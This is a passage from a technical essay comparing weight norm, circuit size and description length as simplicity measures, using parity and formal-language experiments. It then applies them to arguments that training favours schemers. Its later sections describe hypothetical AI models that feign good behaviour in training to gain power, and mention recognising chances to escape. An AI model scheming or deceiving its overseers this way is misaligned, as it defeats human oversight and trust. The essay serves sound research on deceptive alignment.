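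The norm also depends on how smooth the function is. A small circuit can compute a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, but a network needs larger and larger weights to approximate the jump more closely. Both sides of Jacot's inequality therefore include a term that measures how abruptly the function changes. Among functions with equally small circuits, the smoother ones tend to have smaller norms.

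The theorem describes how the norm grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the main question for parity is how the norm grows with the number of inputs, $d$. The theorem doesn't settle this because its constants depend polynomially on the number of inputs and outputs. A circuit computes full parity with about $4d$ gates, but the norm could still be of order $d$ or $d^5$. Polynomial constants can't account for exponential growth, so inner product mod 2, which also has a circuit of linear size, can't have an exponential norm here.

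A weight norm that matched circuit size exactly would still not match program length. Jacot points out that a learner searching for the smallest circuit does worse than one searching for the shortest program when the program's running time is much greater than its length. Full parity has such a program, a one-line loop that runs $d$ times, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for each pass.

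## What trained and randomly drawn networks do

Musat's theorem about looped networks assumes a learner that finds the best network. Training is a single search that may not find it, so a trained network could get parity wrong either because a wrong answer scores better than the right one on the training objective, or because the search missed a better-scoring network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran an experiment on parity that can distinguish between these explanations.

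### Transformers trained on parity

Shaw and colleagues trained small transformers on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They trained the first transformer to minimise the ordinary prediction error and the second to minimise a description length, which is that error plus the number of bits needed to specify the weights. Gradient descent can't work with a count of bits directly, so the second transformer has a probability distribution for each weight, and its loss includes the distance between that distribution and a prior that many weights share. A weight that can vary widely without harming predictions needs few bits. The prior can have several peaks, which training adjusts, so weights that cluster on a few values also need few bits.

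The third transformer used the second objective but started from weights that Shaw and colleagues had set by hand. Each of its 42 layers moves one position along the string and updates a running parity, so together the layers carry out the loop with one bit of state.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
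| Random | Prediction error | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks fit every training example. Guessing would score about 50% on the longer strings. The hand-set network's code is about 3,200 times shorter than the second network's, so the second network's poor result is a failure of the search. The failure is large, because writing down 100,000 yes-or-no labels takes only 100,000 bits, and the network found by training takes 28 times as many. Shaw and colleagues also tried plain stochastic gradient descent in place of the Adam optimiser, and it did worse still. Its network needed 158,000 bits for the labels alone and scored 49.6% on longer strings.

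During training they multiplied the penalty on the weights by 0.001. This kept its strength relative to the error about the same, because each step summed the error over only 128 of the 100,000 examples, roughly the same fraction.

The evidence that the objective is sound is weaker. The hand-set network only gives an upper limit on the smallest description length, and some shorter network might fail on long strings. A network that fits the data with a code of up to 870 bits is almost certainly right on more than 99% of strings like those in training. This follows because there are fewer than $2^{871}$ such codes, and a function that is wrong on 1% of the training distribution fits 100,000 random examples with probability of about $2^{-1450}$. But the training strings have at most 20 bits, so this argument doesn't show that the network is right on strings of 40 bits.

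To see where the search goes wrong, Shaw and colleagues studied a much smaller problem, in which a two-layer network has to copy four bits. A hand-set solution took 99 bits in total, while the best run from random weights took 337. Eight of the hand-set weights are 20 and the rest are zero, so their squares add up to 3,200. The solution's code is short because its weights take few different values. In the trained network, the prior had collapsed into a single broad peak.

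A single Gaussian peak at zero is also the prior that corresponds to weight decay, and one can calculate what it costs. Suppose the sign of one weight has to store one bit. Let the weight have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the prior have standard deviation 1. For a fixed ratio $r=m/\sigma$, which determines how reliably the sign comes out right, the best choice of $\sigma$ gives a cost of

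$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+r^2)\ \text{bits}.$$

For 99.9% reliability this is 1.7 bits. With a prior that has two narrow peaks at $-1$ and $+1$, storing the same bit takes exactly 1 bit, with almost no risk of error. Shaw and colleagues conclude that replacing the adjustable prior with a fixed Gaussian one multiplies the number of bits needed to store a program by a constant factor, which is small compared with the factor of 3,200 from the search.

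### Sensitivity in transformers

A function is sensitive if flipping a single input bit often changes its value. Full parity is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any bit of any input changes its value. Transformers have particular difficulty with sensitive functions.

An attention step replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average over all $n$ positions, using positive weights that add up to 1. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, no weight can be much above $1/n$, so flipping one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that the effect remains this small through any fixed number of layers. To compute the parity of 1,000 bits, some later step therefore has to turn a difference of around one thousandth into the opposite answer. The problem is milder in a two-layer ReLU network, where a flipped bit moves the normalised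 sum by $2/\sqrt d$.

A transformer can still compute parity. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one that does in 2022, and showed that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can supply the magnification. Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that such solutions are fragile. Magnifying small differences between inputs also magnifies small errors in the weights, so as the input gets longer, the weights that compute parity become isolated points surrounded by weights that perform much worse. In their experiments, the loss around trained solutions for parity became steeper as the strings got longer.

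This obstacle doesn't depend on the length of the program or directly on the weight norm. A transformer can avoid it by writing down each running parity before computing the next. Each step then depends on two bits, so none is very sensitive, and Hahn and Rofin found that this makes parity easy to learn. The hand-set network of Shaw and colleagues also works step by step, but through its layers, each of which attends to a neighbouring position instead of averaging over the string.

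Sparse functions are also less sensitive, since flipping most input bits doesn't change their output. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, and that trained ones learn sparse Boolean functions almost perfectly even when some labels are wrong. Later work by Xinting Huang, Hahn and colleagues describes a class of tasks for which transformers trained on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones. Parity is outside this class, which is consistent with the 56.4% in the table.

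### Recurrent networks that start from an exact solution

Starting training at a correct network tests whether the objective keeps it there, without relying on the search to find it. The parity loop is small enough to work out by hand. Weight decay favours rebalancing its layers, which changes the first unit's weights from 1 to $2^{-1/4}$ on the inputs and $2^{1/4}$ on the output.

In exact arithmetic the function stays the same. But rounded to three decimals, the two weights are 0.841 and 1.189, and their product is 0.999949 instead of 1. The stored parity shrinks by that factor each time the network reads a zero, so a stored 1 falls below one half after about 13,600 zeros. The original weights have a slightly larger norm and a much shorter description, and they keep the stored parity from shrinking however many zeros the network reads.

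In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found a leak like this in trained networks. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates control what stays in memory, on the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings are some number of $a$s followed by the same number of $b$s. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings, with training strings of $n$ up to 21. The best network was right up to $n=72$, after which it began to accept strings with one $b$ missing.

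They also built an LSTM that counts correctly for every $n$. Its gates must be saturated, meaning fully open or fully closed, so many of its weights are 127 or more. Its squared weights add up to over 400,000, compared with roughly 420 for the trained network, but the two networks have the same training error to three digits. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights, the flawed trained network therefore has the lower penalized training error once $\lambda$ exceeds about $2.5\times10^{-9}$, far below any value used in practice.

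Weights of 127 are larger than necessary. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, weights of 20 are enough to saturate the gates, but the sum of squares would still be about 10,000. Under a description-length score, the two networks rank in the opposite order, with 3,920 for the exact network and 5,880 for the trained one.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six languages. A genetic search started from a population that included an exact recurrent network. It mutated the networks and selected among them by training error plus a penalty, which was the sum of absolute weights (L1), the sum of squared weights (L2) or the length of a code for the whole network. In one set of runs the search could change the architecture, and in another it could change only the weights and biases. The table gives the results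 for $a^nb^n$ and for Dyck-1, the language of correctly matched brackets. "Excess" is how far the test loss is above the best possible value.

| Language | Penalty | Code length, free architecture | Excess | Code length, weights only | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | Exact network at the start | 139 | 0.0% | 139 | 0.0% |
| | Description length | 139 | 0.1% | 139 | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 460 | 0.2% | 217 | 0.2% |
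| | L2 | 600 | 11.4% | 268 | 0.1% |
| | None | 430 | 13.0% | 385 | 0.2% |
| Dyck-1 | Exact network at the start | 113 | 0.0% | 113 | 0.0% |
| | Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 113 | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 259 | 1.1% |
| | L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 408 | 1.2% |
| | None | 353 | 15.1% | 355 | 1.3% |

The L2 runs replaced the exact networks with much longer and less accurate ones when the architecture could also change. When only the weights could change, the L2 penalty did little harm, and on $a^nb^n$ it did as well as the description length.

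The published norms and training losses show that a badly chosen penalty strength explains only part of the L2 results. The exact Dyck-1 network has squared weights that sum to 15 and a training loss of 1,544.5. The L2 network from the weights-only run has a sum of 5.3 and a training loss of 1,537.3. Both values are lower, so this network has a lower penalized loss than the exact network at any L2 penalty strength.

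The size of the winner's excess does depend on the regularization strength $\lambda$. The free-architecture L2 network has an excess of 10.7%, a training loss of 1,479.4 and a sum of 24.7. For $\lambda$ above about 3, it ranks below the weights-only network, whose excess is 1.2%. Changing $\lambda$ does not help for $a^nb^n$, because the network with an excess of 11.4% has both a smaller norm and a smaller training loss than the exact one.

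Abudy and colleagues also trained the exact networks by gradient descent with $\lambda=1$. On Dyck-1, the L2 penalty raised the excess from 0.8% to 4.4%, but it raised the training loss too, which suggests that a strength of 1 was too high. The code for the weights grew from 148 bits to about 4,870 with or without the penalty, because even tiny gradient steps turn short fractions into long ones.

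The description-length results depend on the choice of code. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode the sign, the numerator and the denominator. In this code, the weight $1/10$ takes 13 bits, while the smaller weight $1117/50{,}000$ takes 57. The code suits networks that count, because counting needs weights like 1 and $-1$.

The starting networks for both languages in the table also came from earlier searches that minimised a description length, so the same kind of objective could be expected to keep them. The networks that Abudy and colleagues built by hand are a fairer test. For sums with nested brackets, the description-length search shortened the code from 967 bits to 431 without losing accuracy. For a fragment of English, it shortened the code from 870 bits to 414 with an excess of 2.0%, compared with 21.0% for L2. But the shortened English network gave zero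 probability to a symbol that can occur, so it was no longer exact. The listed settings include only one random seed, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### Grokking a parity of three bits

In grokking, a network fits its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones until much later, when its performance on them suddenly improves. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units, trained on 1,000 examples of the parity of three bits out of 40. About 24 examples are enough to identify the three bits, since there are only 9,880 possible sets.

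They measured how many units the network used by removing those with the smallest input weights until a prediction changed. This number fell by orders of magnitude when accuracy on new inputs jumped. In five runs, the final networks used 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

Until shortly before the transition, the units that ended up computing the parity had about the same average norm as the rest. Their norms then grew rapidly despite weight decay, which was on throughout, while those of the other units slowly decayed towards zero. The plots show averages for groups of units, not the norm of the whole network. The total could have fallen even as six or eight units grew, because nearly a thousand others were shrinking. Merrill and colleagues describe the process as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the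 weight decay and with four relevant bits.

Eight is the number of ANDs it takes to match every setting of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also found a variant with six units. They suggest that the trained networks compute parity in this way. A smaller solution exists, which counts the ones with four units, but training never found it. With $X=x_1+x_2+x_3$, it is

$$1+2[X-1]_+-[X+1]_+-[-X-1]_+ ,$$

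where the constant 1 takes up one unit.

It would be easy to take this as another failure of the search, but the four-unit network doesn't have the smallest norm. The penalty in these experiments covers the biases as well as the weights. Counting half the sum of squares after rebalancing, the network above costs 9. The network with eight ANDs,

$$\tfrac12\sum_{w\in\{\pm1\}^3}\chi(w)\,[\,w\cdot x-1\,]_+ ,$$

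costs 8, because each unit has an outer weight of $\tfrac12$ and an input vector of length 2 once the bias is included. No network can cost less. A unit whose input weights and bias together have length 1 has a correlation of at most $1/8$ with the parity of three bits, so the outer weights must add up to at least 8.

Another network that counts the ones with four units also reaches the minimum:

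$$\tfrac32[X-1]_+-\tfrac12[X+1]_+-\tfrac32[-X-1]_++\tfrac12[1-X]_+ .$$

Replacing its last two units with four of the ANDs gives a network with six units and the same norm. Networks with four, six or eight units can therefore all have the smallest norm, so weight decay gives no reason to prefer the one with four, whereas a code that lists the weights one by one would. Merrill and colleagues did not compare the trained weights with these formulas, so their networks may not have reached the minimum norm.

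### Functions from random weights

Another way to study which functions a network tends to compute is to draw its weights at random, without training, and record the function that results. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drawing $10^8$ sets of weights for networks with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits, so if all were equally likely, no function should have appeared twice. Some appeared very often, and these had simple tables of answers.

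They used the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the table in place of program length. A compressor reads the 128 answers in order and starts a new phrase each time it completes a string that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of phrases times $\log_2128=7$, averaged over reading the table forwards and backwards. They found that a function with complexity $\tilde K$ had probability at most about $2^{-0.38\tilde K}$.

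Valle-Pérez and colleagues do not single out parity, but one can calculate its complexity. With the inputs in numerical order, the table for full parity is the start of the Thue–Morse sequence, $0110100110010110\ldots$, and the compressor splits its 128 entries into 13 phrases. This gives parity a complexity of 91, compared with 21 for a single input bit and roughly 150 for a random table. The bound limits parity's probability to about $4\times10^{-11}$, so it should not appear in $10^8$ draws.

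For seven bits, this measure places parity in the middle of the range. With more inputs, parity moves toward the simple end, because each extra input doubles the table but adds only two phrases. At 20 inputs, parity has a complexity of 780 in a table with a million entries, which is extremely simple by this measure.

However, the bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Suppose the inputs are $\pm1$ and the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero. Reversing the signs of the first-layer weights on one input then gives an equally likely network. A majority vote with any pattern of signs therefore has the same probability as the ordinary majority vote. There are $2^d$ such patterns, so the ordinary majority vote has probability at most $2^{-d}$, even though its program is one line long. Like the R-norm, this probability is the same whether the signs follow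 a simple pattern or are arbitrary.

Reversing an input of full parity only changes its overall sign, so full parity has no such family of equally likely functions and is rare for a different reason. A network's output can be written as a weighted sum of all $2^d$ parities. If the output has the same sign as full parity at every input, then the coefficient of full parity equals the average absolute value of the output, and none of the other $2^d-1$ coefficients can be larger in absolute value. But in a wide network with Gaussian weights, the parities of many bits typically have the smallest coefficients, as one would expect from the tiny correlations that Shoshani and Shamir proved.

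Parity has a very short program, but measures of sensitivity rate it as highly complex. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* counts how often neighbouring inputs have different answers. Parity scores 1, the maximum, while random functions score about 0.5, and the paper uses parity as a starting point for generating very complex functions. It also notes that parity has an internal structure that random functions lack. Valle-Pérez and colleagues tried a version that adds a second term for inputs two flips apart. Flipping two bits never changes a parity, so its total is $1+0$. A random function's total is about $0.5+0.5$, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

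### Changing the strength of the bias

Unless the bias toward simple functions can be varied, its link to good predictions could be a coincidence. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing the standard deviation of the random weights in ten-layer tanh networks. At a standard deviation of 1, these networks favour simple functions about as strongly as ReLU networks do. Larger standard deviations push them into a chaotic regime, where nearby inputs can produce very different outputs, and weaken the preference.

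Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. Nearly every draw still gave a complex function, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, faster than the probability of each one falls. At a standard deviation of 1, the two rates are about equal, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely.

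Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on the other 64. On very complex targets, both did badly. They could predict what training found well by multiplying the probabilities from random draws by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. So for seven-bit functions, the preference that comes from random weights explains much of the outcome, without any penalty on the norm.

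For ReLU networks, changing the size of the random weights barely altered the bias, but changing the activation function does alter it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues used a search to design an activation function for each task. For image classification, the search found a function close to a ReLU. For tables of mixed data, regression, data with misleading shortcuts and algorithmic tasks that show grokking, it found functions that favour more complex solutions and predict better.

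## What parity does to arguments that training favours simple goals

AI safety researchers call a model a schemer if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In training, it would behave the same as a model with the goal its developers intended, so the training data doesn't favour either one, and which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that this bias probably favours the schemer, partly because a schemer can be simpler. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, examined the argument at length and found it weaker than Hubinger had.

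The argument assumes that training favours simpler models among those that perform equally well. The intended goal, "act in accordance with human values", may need a long description. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends far enough into the future, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all such goals. Its goal can therefore be very short to describe, so training may favour schemers.

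### Code length, parameter count and weight norm

In the talk, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that the weights implement. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every capable model needs much the same picture of the world and planning procedure, so only the objectives differ in length. The intended objective gets longer as developers ask for more complicated things, while the schemer's can stay as short as "gold coins". Hubinger doesn't know how large the difference is, and describes developers as "some number of bits underwater". A modest intervention might make up for 10 bits, but 10,000 could require a fundamentally different way of training.

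Hubinger's evidence that training prefers simple models is about weights rather than code. One example is grokking, which Hubinger agrees in a note came mostly from weight decay. Another is work by Mingard and colleagues, in which gradient descent found functions with roughly the probabilities they have under random Gaussian weights. Grokking supports a norm-based prior, and the Mingard result supports a prior that comes from Gaussian weights. Neither prior implies a preference for short code, and parity is a counterexample to that inference.

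Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity" and prefers "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which should improve performance in training.

Parity has a short program, but the two-layer network that computes it on 1,024 bits by counting the ones has 1,023 units and over a million input weights. A majority vote with random signs has a program about a thousand bits longer, but it needs only two units and 2,048 input weights, and its R-norm is much smaller. A goal with a short description could likewise take more parameters and a larger norm than a goal with a long description.

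Parity weakens the argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simple, but it doesn't show that schemers need a large weight norm. The function that returns a single input bit has both a short program and a small norm, and a schemer's goal might be more like that function than like parity.

### Short patterns that get no discount

Palindromes show a different gap between code and weights. A string is a palindrome if every bit equals its mirror image, which a one-line program can check. For an even number of bits, so can the network

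$$\sum_{i=1}^{d/2}|x_i-x_{d+1-i}|\;-\;1 ,$$

which is $-1$ on palindromes and at least $1$ on all other strings. Its R-norm is $\sqrt2\,d$, or 1,448 for 1,024 bits. Averaging over many directions helps again. If one replaces the sum with the average of $|\sum_i\pm(x_i-x_{d+1-i})|$ over all choices of signs, the output still has these properties and the norm falls to $2\sqrt d=64$.

A network can recognise palindromes with a small weight norm, but not because the pattern is regular. A network that compares each bit with an arbitrary partner instead of its mirror image has exactly the same norm. There are about $2^{4382}$ ways to divide 1,024 bits into pairs, so a typical pairing needs a program of over 4,000 bits.

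Each repeated step adds to a network's weight norm, which matters when the training data leave something out. If no example tests a particular pair of bits, a network can reduce its weight norm by ignoring that pair, whereas a program with a loop would need extra code to skip it. Similarly, if a network is trained to copy binary numbers and all the examples are odd, the last bit is always 1, so a constant output for that bit fits the data and needs no connection to the input.

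A goal like "gold coins, for ever" has a short description because one rule covers all future times. Hubinger argues that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a small change to the model. That is plausible if the network already plans over long periods with the same weights it uses for short ones. If it doesn't, adding "for ever" may greatly increase the weight norm, even though it takes little code. A reply posted under the talk makes a similar objection, that the world model and planning procedure must first be able to handle the long term.

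### The critics' reasons

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the simplicity argument partly because "simple" can stand for almost any preference until someone chooses the language. Ebtekar and colleagues and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) make the same point. If the language gives likely hypotheses short codes, then "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood", and the argument assumes what it should prove. Weight norm avoids this circularity because its definition doesn't mention likelihood, but proponents of the argument would then have to show that schemers' goals have a small norm.

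Belrose and Pope also argue that neural networks are biased against scheming, because they tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The password check from the earlier ranking of functions suggests that this objection is weaker than it looks, since its output is different for only one string and its R-norm is far lower than parity's. Parity has a high R-norm because its output changes whenever any single input bit flips. A model that behaves well except in one rare situation is closer to the password check, although recognising a real opportunity to escape would take far more than matching a fixed string.

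Their other example is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This argument has some force for a single pass through a network, but less for models that write out their reasoning. These models apply the same weights at every step, and transformers learn parity easily when they can write down each intermediate result.

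Belrose and Pope also parody the argument that training favours simple goals. An overfitted network can compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside its training examples, so by the same reasoning training should favour overfitting. They consider this conclusion plainly false. For parity in a two-layer network, however, a norm-based prior does favour overfitting, because memorising 12,400 examples on 1,024 bits takes a smaller weight norm than computing parity. A description-length prior favours parity, because a lookup table has to store 12,400 answers and a program for parity takes one line. The parody therefore doesn't refute every simplicity argument, but it shows that the choice of simplicity measure can reverse the result.

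The title of their essay refers to a related argument, that more possible goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour, so a schemer is the likelier outcome. Steven Byrnes replied under the essay that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A short specification leaves more bits free, so more complete programs contain it. This equivalence holds for bit strings but not for weight norms. An ordinary majority vote has a small norm, but random weights hardly ever produce it.

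*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continues the dispute, and estimates of the probability of scheming differ widely. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), puts it at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, sides with them and calls the arguments for deceptive alignment "flimsy".

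### Goals that point to existing concepts

Even if training does favour short goals, the advantage may be small. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million on average. A schemer would save less than that, because it still has to understand what its developers want in order to play along. It could save only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

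According to the same reply under Hubinger's talk, a schemer needs a full representation of the training objective to do well in training, and some way for its planning to refer to that objective. A model with the intended goal can use the same reference, so its goal needn't have a longer description than the schemer's.

Carlsmith puts an upper limit on the remaining difference. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a typical goal then takes at most 50 more parameters than the simplest one, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

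Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simpler goals. If shorter goals are favoured because they free up parameters, 50 out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training chose models with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, an advantage of 50 bits would multiply the odds by $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore reassuring only if simplicity matters because it frees up parameters.

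Measuring simplicity by weight norm gives yet another answer. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is concept number 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi is number 125,355, so their addresses take about 4 and 17 bits. Suppose instead that a network has one unit for each concept, and that a single weight connects the chosen unit to the part that selects actions. The size of that weight depends on how strongly the unit responds, not on the unit's number. To produce an effect of size 1, a unit with activation 10 needs a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, while a unit with activation 0.1 needs a weight of 10, whose square is 100.

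In this toy model, the goals that require the least weight norm involve the concepts that the network represents most strongly. Training might strengthen the concepts it uses most, including the intended goal and the reward itself. Carlsmith raises the same possibility for parameter simplicity and notes that it would help non-schemers too. Without some such effect, a strong preference for simplicity would have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen.

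### Depth, reuse and other biases

The parity example uses a two-layer network, but the concern about scheming is about large models, which are deep and reuse computation. In the looped transformer that Musat analysed, the smallest norm does match program length up to a logarithmic factor. However, this result can't rank two large models that differ only in their goals, because it describes only ratios for very long programs. In a program of a trillion bits, an error of one part in a million is a million bits, far more than the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate. Jacot's comparison of norm with circuit size is even looser.

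Training also has biases other than the norm. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) traces inductive biases to the architecture and to the learning algorithm, which includes the optimiser, the objective and the regularisers. A bias towards faster computation may also matter. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that it should play along. Hubinger agrees that this counts against schemers but expects it to help little, since developers build larger models so that they can do more computation.

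Training also moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one, rather than choosing directly among functions. Two settings that compute the same function can have different gradients with respect to the weights, so further training can change them in different ways. A network that implements a short program has no influence on training unless a series of these small steps leads to it.

In one part of Hubinger's account, though, the norm may be decisive. Once a model schemes, it performs equally well in training whatever its ultimate goal is, so the training error no longer affects that goal. Hubinger notes that only regularisation can still change it. If the regulariser is weight decay, it favours goals with a smaller weight norm, and these need not have shorter descriptions. Carlsmith argues that if training will keep changing the model's goal anyway, playing along does less to protect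 that goal, so the model has less reason to scheme.

### What a measurement would need

No one has measured how much weight norm a goal requires. Doing so would take models with the same abilities and the same behaviour in training but different goals, and a test outside training that shows which goal each model has.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt. Many models learned to classify strings of brackets from data on which two rules give the same answers. One rule checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other checks whether the brackets nest correctly. The models' answers on strings outside the training distribution then showed which rule each model followed. In a two-layer ReLU network on 1,024 brackets, checking for equal numbers has an R-norm of at most 64, while the obvious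 network for nesting, with a unit for every odd-length prefix, has a norm of about 21,900. Another network for nesting may have a smaller norm. A rule about brackets is also not a goal, so testing arguments about goals would require models that plan.

Measuring the norms of trained models would give only upper limits on the smallest norm, because training can miss far better solutions, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. So researchers would have to build good solutions by hand, or start from models known to have each goal and search for smaller weights that preserve it.

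Layer normalisation causes a further problem, because shrinking the weights in front of it doesn't change the function. The contribution of those weights to the sum of squares therefore has no positive minimum, so researchers would need a norm that this rescaling doesn't affect.

To account for concepts learned in pretraining, both models should start from the same pretrained network, and the comparison should use the norm of the whole network, since that is what weight decay penalises. The goals should also vary independently in description length and in how strongly the network already represents their concepts. Otherwise a short goal might have a small norm only because the network already represents its concept well. Researchers would also have to train many models without fixing the goal in advance, and check whether training produces the goals with smaller norms more often.
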